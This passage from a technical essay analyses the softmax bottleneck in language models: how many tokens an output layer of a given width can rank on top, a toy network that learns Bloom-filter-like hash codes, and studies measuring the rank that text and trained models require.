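4. The chosen tokens stay on top if a is larger than a√(k/d) × √(2 ln V), which simplifies to k < d/(2 ln V).

For GPT-2 small, ln V is about 10.8, so the limit is 768/21.6, or about 35 tokens. The logit a cancels out, so increasing the norm of h does not raise the limit.

Even if the chosen tokens have the highest logits, 50,000 unlikely tokens can together take a lot of the probability. We can estimate their total because the average of exp(z), for a normal variable z with mean zero, is e to the power of half the variance. With 20 chosen tokens at a logit of 16 each, the rest of GPT-2 small's vocabulary would get a little under 1%. Raising a lowers this share at first, but it also spreads out the other logits, and beyond about d/k the wider spread makes the share grow again. At the best value of a, the expected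 share of the other tokens is roughly (V/k)·e^(−d/2k). With a small correction for rows that are not exactly perpendicular, this comes to about 0.002% for k = 20, 4% for k = 35 and 40% for k = 50, so the scheme starts to break down at around k = 35.

Precision is no longer a problem. In the 20-token case, h has length about 72, and rounding it to 16 bits changes a typical logit by about 0.01.

The table applies the estimate to the models from the first section. The last column is half the width, which is the largest k for which some W could put every set of k tokens on top.

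| Model | Width d | Random W, least-norm h: d/(2 ln V) | Any W: d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 35 | 384 |
| GPT-3 175B | 12,288 | 567 | 6,144 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 696 | 8,192 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 174 | 2,048 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 304 | 3,584 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 298 | 3,584 |

The derivation is a heuristic, but two results suggest that it has about the right form. For a single chosen token and a vocabulary of 10,000, it gives a minimum width of 18. Grivas and colleagues found a width of 30 for random matrices, under the stricter condition that all 10,000 tokens be reachable.

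In the other result, Zucchet and colleagues prove that when W is random, a width of order k·ln(V/k) is enough to bring the output close to the uniform distribution over any k tokens, even if h is slightly wrong. When k is much smaller than V, this width grows in nearly the same way as 2k ln V. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so it can't confirm the figure of 35 itself.

Their h also differs from the least-norm solution in using the d − k dimensions that solution leaves empty. It gives the chosen tokens equal logits and keeps the largest absolute value of any logit outside the set as small as possible, with a penalty on the length of h. For vectors scaled to length one, the chosen tokens then lead by a margin of order 1/√k for every possible set, whereas the moment curve's margin collapses. The estimate of 35 tokens at GPT-2 small's width assumes the simplest choice of h, so a random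 W might handle more if the layers produce a better h. Another option is a hash code like the one Gibson's toy network seems to have learned, which the next section describes.

### Does the bottleneck matter for likely tokens?

In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) derive bounds under which even a randomly initialised W can produce accurate probabilities for a rather large number of the most likely tokens. Their experiments on both random and trained matrices support this. They also derive a maximum for the number of probabilities that any trained W can specify, but they question whether the bottleneck significantly limits what language models can do.

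This result and the jester's bow example can both hold. Chang and McCallum needed only two likely words to make the softmax fail, but their example relies on a parallelogram, and a random W has none. Its rows for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" point in four unrelated directions, so any two of them can be the most likely words. Training tends to create parallelograms, which makes certain sets of words harder to single out than they would be in a random matrix of the same width.

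A theorem about random matrices therefore establishes what a given width allows, and a trained model may do worse. Tests on trained matrices are more or less reassuring depending on which sets of tokens they cover. Sets drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 will almost never contain two opposite corners of a parallelogram, but sentences that name two related things often do. Chang and McCallum found a clear loss in performance on such sentences but very little on ordinary web text. Together, the results suggest that the arrangement of the rows sometimes prevents a model from getting the likely tokens right, but the width does not.

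### Finding the right vector

A more basic objection is that all of these constructions prove only that a suitable h exists for each set of tokens. A language model has to compute h from the text, and nothing above shows that its layers can.

How hard this would be depends on the code. The least-norm solution for a random W is roughly the sum of the chosen tokens' rows, and transformers are well suited to computing sums. One layer could add the row for "coffee" to the residual stream and another could add the row for "juice", without depending on each other.

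The moment curve doesn't allow this. Its polynomial is a product, so every entry of h depends on the whole set. In the six-token example, the polynomial is −(t + 1)² for "coffee" alone and −(t − 2)² for "juice" alone. Adding the two vectors puts "milk" and "soup" on top, because they lie closest to the midpoint between "coffee" and "juice". Zucchet and colleagues' choice of h for a random W is demanding in a different way, because it requires solving an optimisation problem over the entire vocabulary for each set.

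They also tested how many contexts the model could get right when h was fixed at a random vector for each context and only W was trained. With a vocabulary of 128 tokens and a width of 128, it could get about 1,030 contexts right when each had four possible next tokens, and about 385 when each had 16. If the earlier layers could set h freely, the same output layer could represent all 10.7 million sets of four tokens. They prove that, with fixed random vectors, the number of contexts W can store grows in proportion to V·d/k, up to logarithmic factors. So a larger set of tokens uses more of the output layer's capacity, unless the earlier layers supply vectors that already reflect which tokens belong together.

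Grivas and colleagues raise a similar worry about single tokens. Their quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average for the language models, but thousands of steps for some tokens in certain translation models. It failed to reach 8, 3 and 366 tokens in three translation models that differed only in their random starting weights. Gradient descent, the method that trains these networks, is also a step-by-step search. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that it will have difficulty moving h into regions that their own search could hardly find, so a token could be reachable in principle but very hard for the network to produce.

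Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on text whose true next-word distributions they knew. They generated the text so that each word depended only on the previous two, using word frequencies from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then compared the model's predictions with the true distributions. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the error grew with the number of plausible next words, and it consistently came from the model giving probability to words that could not come next. Increasing the width reduced the error in contexts with many plausible next words but made almost no difference where only one word could follow. We would expect this if the required width grows with k.

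Wider models did better, but so did models trained on different targets. The models normally learned from sampled next words, as language models do. When Zucchet and colleagues trained them on the true distributions instead, predictions in contexts with many plausible words improved in much the same way, without added dimensions. Some of the error that looks like a shortage of dimensions must therefore come from learning. The same pattern appeared in natural text when they compared the language model OLMo-2 1B with the larger OLMo-2 13B, which stood in for the unknown true distribution. That comparison can't separate the two causes, because the larger model only approximates the true distribution and the two models differ in much more than width.

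## A toy network that learns a hash code

The layers of a transformer can easily add up the rows of the chosen tokens, but with a random W this sum approximates the exact least-norm solution poorly. The rows are not quite perpendicular, so their overlaps make the logits unequal. With ten tokens, a width of 260 and an h long enough to give each chosen token a logit of about 25, the ten logits have a standard deviation of about 5. A gap of 5 between two logits is a factor of about 150 in probability, so a few of the ten tokens would get nearly all the probability. The exact solution makes the logits equal, but it requires solving a new system of equations for every set of tokens. Alex Gibson doubts that trained networks learn to do this, because it involves inverting a matrix that changes with the input. Gibson's 2026 post, *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, describes a small network that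 starts from a sum and corrects it with one hidden layer.

### The task

Each training example is a random set of k different tokens, each with a random positive weight. The network receives the weighted sum of the tokens' embeddings and must output a probability of 1/k for each of the k tokens and zero for all others, whatever the weights. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the output, which here equals the cross-entropy minus ln k.

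The network has one hidden layer, an unembedding matrix and a residual stream much narrower than its vocabulary. The hidden layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it, as a transformer layer does. Its neurons are ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

The random weights represent the rest of a model, which might be adjusting individual logits while this mechanism operates. The uniform target is less restrictive than it looks, because once k tokens have equal logits far above all the others, small adjustments can set their relative probabilities. The polynomials in the previous section do this with k − 1 extra dimensions, regardless of vocabulary size. When Gibson trained a network to output arbitrary probabilities over the k tokens, it learned the same hidden layer as in the uniform task.

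### The hand-built solution

Gibson's explanation of the trained network starts from a hand-written solution that copies a Bloom filter, which stores a set in a row of bits that all start off. To add an item, the filter computes several hash functions, each of which maps the item to one position, and switches on the bits at those positions. To look up an item, it checks whether all of that item's bits are on. Every stored item passes this check, and an item that was never stored passes only if other items have switched on all its bits, which is a false positive.

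In the network, the d entries of the stream play the part of the bits:

1. Each token gets a hash, a random choice of m of the d positions. Its embedding is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere.
2. The input is the weighted sum of k such embeddings. It is positive at every position that belongs to at least one of the k hashes (their union) and zero elsewhere. Its size varies with the weights and with how many hashes share the position.
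3. The hidden layer has one neuron per position. Each neuron measures how far its entry x exceeds a threshold b, which is no larger than the smallest weight, and subtracts the excess. Since x − ReLU(x − b) is the smaller of x and b, every entry in the union becomes b and the rest stay at zero.
4. The rows of W are the same hashes. A token's logit is therefore b times the number of its positions that lie in the union. The k chosen tokens all have the full count of m, so they tie exactly.

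This example uses eight positions, and each hash occupies three of them. The input is "coffee" with weight 1.5 plus "juice" with weight 1, which gives the stream (1.5, 1, 2.5, 0, 0, 1.5, 1, 0). With b = 1, the hidden layer turns this stream into (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The rows of W are the hashes multiplied by 4.

| Token | Hash | Logit without hidden layer | Logit with hidden layer | Probability |
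|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 1, 3, 6 | 22 | 12 | 33.1% |
| juice | 2, 3, 7 | 18 | 12 | 33.1% |
| water | 1, 2, 6 | 16 | 12 | 33.1% |
| milk | 1, 2, 5 | 10 | 8 | 0.6% |
| tea | 1, 4, 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.0% |
| soup | 4, 5, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

Without the hidden layer, "coffee" would be about 55 times as likely as "juice". With it, the two are equally likely, but so is "water", because "coffee" covers two of its three positions and "juice" covers the third. "Milk" comes close to tying, with only one position that neither word covers. If the vocabulary didn't contain "water", "coffee" and "juice" would get 49.5% each.

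### Evidence from the trained network

Gibson trained the network by gradient descent on freshly drawn sets and didn't build in any hashes, but the weights from tokens to hidden neurons still fell into two separate clusters. Labeling each weight by its cluster gives every token a binary hash, and the pattern of bits looks random.

The weights from the hidden neurons back to the logits also form two clusters, one of them negative. The negative weights are in exactly the same places as the positive input weights. The hand-built solution has negative output weights too. The residual connection carries the positive signal that raises these tokens' logits, and the neurons only subtract the excess.

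To see whether the trimming happens, Gibson used the hidden layer's weights to translate the stream into one number per position. Before the hidden layer, the numbers inside the union varied widely and formed clusters that seem to correspond to how many hashes share a position. After the hidden layer, they fell in a narrow range. The positions outside the union were clearly separate from those inside it in every input Gibson tried.

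The network's mistakes also look like those of a Bloom filter. On almost every random set, nearly all the probability goes to the chosen tokens, split almost evenly. On rare sets, their share drops to a lower level, with few cases in between. In these failures, one extra token gets about as much probability as each chosen one, and its hash lies entirely within the union of the chosen tokens' hashes. Tokens with one hash position outside the union get small shares of similar size. In another test over many sets, no unchosen token got a sizeable probability unless the union covered its whole hash. The network also worked on larger sets than it was built for, so k acts as a soft limit.

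A false positive usually comes with several near misses, because both are more likely when the union is large, which happens when the chosen hashes overlap little. The network therefore does better on a given set when the hashes of the tokens in that set overlap more, although hashes need to differ across the whole vocabulary. Gibson points out that this reverses the usual intuition that features active together should not interfere with each other.

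Gibson acknowledges a gap in this account. In the hand-built solution, the chosen tokens have equal logits because all the weights are equal. In the trained network, the positive weights vary in size, so the logits should vary too. Gibson estimated these logits from the largest terms and found more variation than the network's nearly uniform output allows. Something the estimate leaves out must make the logits more even. The estimate is still good enough to explain why false positives are rare, since a single uncovered position lowers a token's logit by far more than this variation. Gibson is satisfied that the network implements a Bloom filter but does not claim to have proved it. It seems hard to explain in any other way why the two patterns of weights match exactly and why the hashes predict which unchosen token will be a false positive.

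### How wide the stream must be

The usual analysis of Bloom filters gives the width that the hand-built solution needs:

1. A position stays off if all k hashes miss it, which has probability (1 − m/d)ᵏ, or about e^(−km/d). Let q be the fraction of positions that are on.
2. The union covers the whole hash of an outsider with probability of about qᵐ.
3. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the expected number of false positives per set is ε ≈ V·qᵐ.
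4. Longer hashes are harder to cover, but they also switch on more positions. For a fixed d, the best compromise is the length that switches on half of them, m = (d/k)·ln 2.
5. Then ε = V/2ᵐ, so m = log₂(V/ε), and

d = k·ln(V/ε) / (ln 2)²

For k = 10, V = 50,000 and ε = 0.01, this gives 321 dimensions and hashes of 22 positions. At most about one set in a hundred then has a false positive. Each halving of ε adds 1.44 × k dimensions, or about 14 here.

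Near misses are more common, at about 0.22 per set with one position uncovered, but a larger W makes them harmless. If each position contributes 4 logits, all outsiders together receive about 0.15% of the probability on average, including false positives. Precision isn't a problem either, because the stream contains only zeros and one other value, and 16-bit arithmetic can represent every logit exactly.

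These figures describe the ideal filter. Gibson's open questions include how dense the learned hashes are and how that density compares with the theoretical optimum.

### Four widths for the same task

The table compares the hash code with the encodings from earlier sections, for ten tokens out of 50,000.

| Encoding | Width | How the layers get h |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension per logit | 50,000 | Set each entry separately |
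| Hash code | about 320 | Add ten hashes, then trim |
| Random W, least-norm h | about 216 | Solve ten equations for each set |
| Moment curve | 20 | Multiply out a polynomial, to impossible precision |

The hash code is more than 150 times narrower than one dimension per logit, but wider than the random W. Part of that difference arises because the hash code is held to a stricter standard. With the random W at a width of 216, an average of about 0.08 outsiders per set still outrank the chosen tokens, and reducing that to 0.01 takes about 260 dimensions. The two failure rates fall almost equally fast as the width grows, roughly as e^(−0.50·d/k) for the random W and e^(−0.48·d/k) for the hash code. So the hash code needs slightly more width, but one ordinary layer can compute it.

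There are about 2¹³⁴ sets of ten tokens, so a code made only of on/off positions needs at least 134 positions to distinguish them all. The moment curve uses only 20 entries because each one stores many digits, which is also why it needs such precise arithmetic.

With ε still at 0.01, the formula allows sets of about 24 tokens at GPT-2 small's width and 207 at Kimi K3's, compared with estimates of 35 and 298 for a random W. Gibson had found it mysterious that a model as narrow as GPT-2 could learn such accurate distributions, but now finds it much less mysterious.

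### Small errors and rare errors

In superposition, every reading of the stream is usually slightly wrong. In a plain sum of k random rows, the noise on each reading is about √(k/d) times the signal, as in the earlier estimate for a random W. With k = 10 and d = 321, the noise is about 0.18 times the signal on all 50,000 readings, for every input. The mean squared error is proportional to k/d, so halving it requires doubling the width d.

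The hash code identifies exactly the right tokens on about 99 sets in 100, and on the remaining one it includes an entire extra token. Halving the average error takes only 14 more dimensions, because the error becomes rarer instead of smaller. Gibson contrasts this logarithmic growth in the number of dimensions with the polynomial growth that ordinary superposition requires, and argues that researchers should consider mechanisms that work with high probability, not only those whose error is always within a bound.

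However, the contrast depends on what happens after the reading. A hash code also produces a range of overlap counts, and an outsider typically has about half its positions covered. Errors are rare only because a later step separates full counts from partial ones. At the output, softmax does this for any encoding. It also suppresses the small noise in a random W's readings, so the random W fails about as rarely as the hash code at a similar width. The difference matters more inside a network, where the next layer might use the readings as they are.

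That case belongs to the theory of computing in superposition, in which a layer evaluates more functions than it has neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) notes that research until then had mostly studied how networks store features in superposition, and derives lower bounds on the number of neurons needed to compute with them. Several proposed mechanisms resemble hashes. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes that networks compute each feature through its own code, which is spread over several neurons and shared by the feature's inputs. Hänni and colleagues (2024) hand-designed constructions that use random sparse binary codes.

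### A second network with binary codes

Researchers disagreed about whether training finds such codes. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of them active at once. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs and ignores the rest, which suggested that the inputs were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to the residual connection, which had the side effect of mixing the inputs into one another's targets. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the dispute as being about how a trained network decodes its features.

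In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the 100 inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all of them about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had the same effect.

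The weights of this network also take two values. Each input strongly activates five to seven neurons, with weights of around 0.34, and has weights of around −0.02 to the rest. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether these groups of neurons identify the inputs, the activity produced by one input was moved onto another input's group of the same size. In every case, the strongest output was the one for the second input.

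They then rebuilt the network from its binary pattern and three numbers: one value for the strong weights, one for the weak weights, and a scale for the decoder, which was a pseudoinverse (the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix). The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, while the best alternative without shared neurons had about 26 times. They also tried patterns of their own. One gave every input the same number of neurons and every neuron the same number of inputs, and kept the overlaps between codes small. It had 1.12 times the trained network's loss. A random pattern with reduced overlaps but no such balance had 1.36 times. The loss therefore depends on how evenly the code is spread, but does not seem to depend on the particular code the network learned.

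This is independent evidence that gradient descent can find sparse binary codes without anyone building them in. The outcome also depends on the loss, since squared error produced no code. Gibson's network and language models both train on cross-entropy, which becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to the right token. That may discourage a network from ignoring half its vocabulary the way the fourth power does, but neither experiment tested this.

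The two networks make different kinds of error. Gibson's network has to identify which tokens are present, while the other network has to reproduce each input's size, so it can't trim everything to one level. Its active inputs always leak a little into the outputs of the inactive ones, and it limits the leak by shrinking all its outputs to about 81% of their correct size. Whether errors are rare therefore depends on the trimming and softmax as well as on the sparse binary code.

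Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim left nearly the same things unexplained as Gibson did, including why the strong weights vary in size and why the trained network performs better than the designed ones. In their network, neurons that serve more inputs have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But when they designed a code in which every neuron served the same number of inputs, the best weights still varied about as much, and forcing them to be equal made the network worse. The uneven weights in Gibson's network may likewise do something useful that the hand-built solution does not.

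### What the toy task leaves out

Gibson draws each set at random, but the likely next tokens in real text are related, so a model might learn overlapping hashes for related tokens. A rough calculation suggests that this could either reduce or increase false positives. Suppose the vocabulary consists of groups of 100 related tokens, and the tokens in a group share 11 of their 22 positions. If all ten chosen tokens come from one group, such as drinks, the union is much smaller than for random hashes, and the expected number of false positives falls from 0.01 to about 0.0002. If the ten tokens come from ten different groups, each of the 990 tokens related to them already has half its hash covered. The other half is also covered with a probability of about 1 in 2,048, so the expected number of false positives rises to about 0.5.

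Those false positives would be related to the right answers, the same kind of mistake as GPT-2 ranking France above Germany in Chang and McCallum's test. No one has reported training the network on related sets, so it is unknown whether learned hashes would overlap this way.

The task also gives the network the embeddings of exactly the tokens it has to output, so the network never has to work out which tokens could come next. Working that out is most of what a language model does. The experiment covers only the last step, turning a set of weighted votes for tokens into a clean distribution over them. For that step, training found a suitable h and the layer that computes it, which answers part of the objection at the end of the previous section.

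Even the last step is simpler here than in a real transformer, whose layers would have to add only votes for plausible tokens to the stream, or keep everything else out of the dimensions that hold the hashes. Weak votes are also a problem, because the hand-built solution needs every weight to be at least b, and a token with a smaller weight would only partly switch on its positions. Gibson considers this an untidy edge case, but in a real model many tokens might get weak votes.

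Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. Gibson claims only that such a mechanism is feasible and that gradient descent can find it in a small network. Finding one in a real model would require specially designed tests, which a later section describes.

### Hash codes by design

*MultiHashFormer* builds hash codes into a language model rather than having the model learn them. Each token gets a signature of three or four numbers. Each number comes from a different hash function and points to one of several thousand shared vectors, called buckets. Tokens can share buckets, but no two tokens have the same signature. At the output, the model predicts the numbers in order, using each prediction to help make the next. A token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its numbers, rescaled so that the probabilities of all real tokens sum to one.

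If the model predicted the numbers independently, this would be an ordinary output layer with a special W. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a token's logit would be the sum of its buckets' scores, and its row of W would be the sum of its bucket vectors. A token's logit in Gibson's network is also a sum over the positions in its hash. The main difference is that MultiHashFormer's buckets are learned vectors and can outnumber the dimensions of the stream, whereas each position in the hand-built filter has its own dimension. MultiHashFormer also conditions each prediction on the earlier ones, so it can produce distributions that a single W of the same width cannot.

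Sharing buckets at random does little harm as long as the signatures are unique. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and about 4,000 buckets per function, roughly eight tokens share each bucket. A model with 1 billion parameters and four such hash functions scored 30.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 30.9% with four times as many buckets. A version with only one number per token, which cannot tell tokens in the same bucket apart, scored 4.3%. Replacing some or all of the random functions with ones that put similarly spelled tokens in the same bucket made no consistent difference.

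The hashed models also did better than ordinary ones in longer training runs. At 1 billion parameters, a version with about as many parameters as the ordinary model scored 35.8% on LAMBADA against 30.4%. At 3 billion, a version with larger hash tables scored 37.3% against 28.6%, although the ordinary model was unusually weak at that size, scoring below the 1-billion-parameter one. At 100 million parameters, the hashed models were not consistently better, and adding four layers to the ordinary model helped more than hashing did on seven of the ten tests. Each result comes from a single training run.

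*MultiHashFormer* credits the gains mainly to a weaker softmax bottleneck. No experiment isolates that cause, and the output stage also does non-linear computation that the ordinary model lacks. The results show that a language model can learn to use random codes that its designers assign to tokens, but they are not evidence that a model with an ordinary output layer would develop such codes by itself.

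## How many dimensions text demands and trained models use

Gibson's hash code can represent any set of ten tokens out of 50,000 in about 320 dimensions, but most of those sets are never needed for text. Some contexts allow only one next token, and others allow thousands. We have to measure how many dimensions this mixture requires, and two published measurements seem to contradict each other. One puts the number above 10,000. In the other, 2,560 dimensions are enough to match the data far better than trained models do.

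### Two conflicting measurements

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, counted which tokens followed each sequence of four tokens in film reviews, in Wikipedia articles and in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Each distinct sequence gives one row of a matrix, which holds the probabilities of all possible next tokens. From the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … they computed the smallest error that any matrix of rank r can have, as a fraction of the whole:

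error(r) = √(σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

With vocabularies of 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, a rank of 1,000 to 2,000 halves the error, but it becomes negligible only at a rank of 10,000 to 15,000. For comparison, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have a width of 7,168. Godey and colleagues concluded that the rank of text is high compared with the usual model widths.

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Izzo took 83,963 contexts of one to 64 tokens from the Pile and counted how often each token followed each context anywhere in the collection. Izzo then gave every context and every token its own vector of 2,560 free numbers, and trained these vectors until the softmax of their dot products matched the counted distributions as closely as possible. No network has to compute the vectors from text,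 so only the rank of the fit limits how closely it can match the distributions.

Izzo used total variation distance to compare how closely the fit and the Pythia models, an open family trained on the Pile, matched the counts. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it runs from 0 to 1. The fit was far closer to the counts than even the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters and a width of 5,120. Izzo concludes that Yang and colleagues' hypothesis of high rank does not hold for these contexts.

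### Linear error exaggerates the demand

The two studies disagree mainly because they measure error at different points. Godey and colleagues approximate the probabilities themselves with a low-rank matrix, whereas Izzo limits the rank of the logits and then applies softmax to get probabilities, as a language model does.

The difference can be large in extreme cases. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens and 50,000 contexts, and each context is always followed by its own distinct token. The matrix of probabilities then has a single 1 in every row and column, so all its singular values equal 1. The error at rank r is √(1 − r/50,000), and halving it takes 37,500 dimensions. An output layer could produce all these distributions with two dimensions in exact arithmetic, by placing the tokens on a circle, or with a few dozen if the rows of W are random.

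Real text has many contexts of this kind, and linear error gives them the most weight. A row that puts all its probability on one token has a squared length of 1, while a row that spreads it evenly over 100 tokens has a squared length of 0.01. The error therefore comes mostly from contexts with one or two continuations, which are the easiest for a softmax layer, and very little from broad distributions, which need the most width. Estimating the rows from counts increases this imbalance, because a four-token sequence that occurs only once has one recorded continuation, whatever else could have followed it.

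So we can't infer much about how wide an output layer should be from the figure of 10,000 to 15,000. Godey and colleagues also derive a bound that applies the same error formula to an ideal W instead of to the probabilities. Under this bound, the loss caused by a limited rank shrinks at least in proportion to the discarded part of W, but they warn that the bound can be loose in practice.

### How hard was the logit fit?

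With 2,560 contexts or fewer, a low-rank fit would prove nothing, because each context could have its own dimension and the rows of W could hold any logits. Izzo's sample has 33 times that many contexts, too many for each to have its own dimension.

However, the number of contexts is not the main difficulty for such a fit, because the polynomial construction described earlier lets a single W of width 2k approximate any distribution over any k tokens, in as many contexts as we like. At a width of 2,560, this covers every context with up to 1,280 different next tokens. By the earlier estimate, a random W with the simplest choice of h would handle about 118. Of Izzo's contexts, 38% occur fewer than 1,000 times, so they cannot have 1,000 different next tokens. About 22% occur fewer than 100 times.

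Many of the more frequent contexts are easy too, because they come from templates and standard code that always continue the same way. The median entropy of the counted distributions is 0.24 nats, equivalent to an even choice between about 1.3 tokens. The fit therefore tests the width mainly on the minority of contexts with many continuations, such as the 6,461 single-token contexts. Izzo reports the errors as one distribution over the whole sample, so it is hard to tell how well the fit did on that minority.

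The comparison with trained models also makes the fit look better than it is. Among the tenth of contexts on which the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was furthest from the counts, the median context occurs only twice in the Pile, so the counts give nearly all the probability to whatever happened to follow it. The fit can reproduce these chance continuations because Izzo scored it on the same contexts it was fitted to, but a useful model should also give probability to other continuations.

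But Izzo also found large errors in contexts where the counts are reliable. One such context is a line of Java code that declares a text variable and stops just before the variable's name. It occurs 14,151 times, yet the largest model's distribution was still at a distance of 0.79 from the counts. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, this model's error tended to rise with the entropy of the counts (rank correlation 0.81).

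Too few output dimensions would produce this pattern, since broad distributions need more width, but the layers that compute h seem to be at least part of the problem. Among the frequent contexts with high entropy, the error tended to be smaller when the context was longer (rank correlation −0.70). The model uses the same W at every context length, so W alone doesn't explain that difference. Izzo also suspects the architecture, and suggests that a longer input may let the layers express more distributions.

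The estimate of 2,560 dimensions for Izzo's sample is therefore generous, since Izzo reports the fit only at that rank and a lower one might have done nearly as well. It is an open question whether a larger sample would need more dimensions. Additional narrow distributions probably would not, because a single W can work for any number of them.

### Training narrower output layers

Another way to estimate how many dimensions text requires is to limit the number available to a trained model. Godey and colleagues froze the layers of Llama-7B and several Pythia models and replaced W with a product of two matrices, AB. B reduces h to r numbers, and A turns those into a logit for every token. They trained both matrices on about 150 million tokens, adjusting the learning rate for each r. Performance suffered noticeably only when r fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size.

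Llama-7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. On this evidence, it needs only about a quarter of its output dimensions to perform almost as well, which is about 3% of its vocabulary size. This comes close to showing that its output encoding is compact in the sense defined at the start, because the new output layer uses only an r-dimensional part of h. It doesn't fully show this, because A and B are newly trained and might use that part differently from the original W.

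The threshold of 1,000 is rough, because Godey and colleagues read it off a plot of perplexity without setting a tolerance in advance. Perplexity is also an average over ordinary text, so it can hide failures in rare contexts. The experiment could also overstate how many dimensions are needed, because the frozen layers had learned to work with a full-rank W. Layers trained with a narrower output layer might arrange h so that fewer dimensions were enough.

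For the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, they also compared the loss at each rank with the error of the best rank-r approximation to the original W. The loss began to rise only when this error exceeded 0.6. An error of 0.6 means the approximation misses 36% of the matrix's squared size. So a rank can be too low to approximate W well and still give acceptable predictions.

They argued that the threshold explains why the smaller Pythia models, up to 410 million parameters, got worse late in training. The 160-million-parameter model, which has a width of 768, fell from a best score of 40.3% on LAMBADA to 38.0%. In the smallest models, the singular values of W became more and more equal during training until, at about the time performance fell, one large value abruptly came to dominate.

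The timing is suggestive, but narrow models also have fewer parameters. Pythia was also the only suitable family with enough saved checkpoints. *Lost in Backpropagation*, a later paper by Godey and Artzi, calls the rank constraint weaker than it might appear. It argues that even if a model can express the right probabilities, it may be hard to train it to produce them.

### Counting dimensions from a model's outputs

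The method that Finlayson et al. and Carlini et al. used to infer the widths of OpenAI's models can also be used to count a trained model's dimensions. In a matrix of log-probabilities from many prompts, the singular values drop sharply to the level of rounding error, and the number of values before the drop is the width.

Public interfaces often return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but some let users add a bias to chosen tokens. A user can then reconstruct the whole distribution by biasing one group of tokens after another. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost for gpt-3.5-turbo at under $1,000.

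The LessWrong post *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* notes that the drop came at the right place for three Pythia models of known width. It gives roughly even odds that gpt-3.5-turbo's width was 4,608, which is within the range Finlayson and colleagues measured, rather than their guess of 4,096. It argues that 4,608 divides conveniently among the processors of an A100, a common chip for running such models.

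Because the count is an exact rank, a result equal to d shows that every dimension carries some signal, but not that the model needs every dimension. The random initial weights already give the outputs full rank, and nothing in training sets a direction to exactly zero. A model with a very compact encoding, or even an untrained one, would therefore very likely give the same count.

### Low rank over whole continuations

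The measurements so far concern only the next token, but a piece of text also influences later tokens. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) measures how many dimensions that influence requires.

They took up to 10,000 text fragments as beginnings and the same number of others as continuations, then joined every beginning to every continuation, even though most pairs don't belong together. For each pair, they recorded the model's next-token logits with the mean subtracted. This gave a matrix with one row for each beginning and one column for each combination of continuation and token. To keep the matrix manageable, they included only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

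The rank of this matrix can exceed the model's width, d. The columns for any single continuation have rank at most d, because all their logits come from the same W. But the logits for different continuations can depend on different properties of the beginnings, so the rank of the whole matrix could be as high as the number of beginnings.

The singular values followed a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and between 0.561 and 0.573 for four smaller models, including Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374.

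The sum of the squared singular values stays finite only when the exponent is above 0.5. In that case, for any given relative error, a fixed rank is enough however large the matrix becomes. When the exponent is below 0.5, the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. Golowich and colleagues expect the same power law to hold for much larger sets of text.

However, the fixed rank can be enormous. The error shrinks as r^(0.5 − α), so halving the error for OLMo-7b requires a rank about 230 million times larger. Even with an exponent of 0.573, the rank must be about 13,000 times larger. Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted exponents tend to fall slightly as the matrices grow, so we can't be sure they would stay above 0.5.

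Their other measure, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is more informative. The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is the sum of pᵢ·log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens, and it equals the increase in cross-entropy from using q when p is correct. They reduced the matrix to rank r, converted the logits back into probabilities for the 50 tokens, and averaged the KL divergence from the original distributions. For OLMo-7b, this average fell roughly as a power law over ranks from 5 to 500, and it fell in much the same way for matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries. Because they chose each approximation to minimise the squared error of the logits, another matrix of the same rank might have a lower divergence.

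The structure appears early in training. In OLMo-1b, the divergence at a given rank dropped sharply at first and then rose slowly for the rest of training. The rise suggests that the model gradually makes finer distinctions, which a low-rank approximation misses.

### Generating text from unrelated prompts

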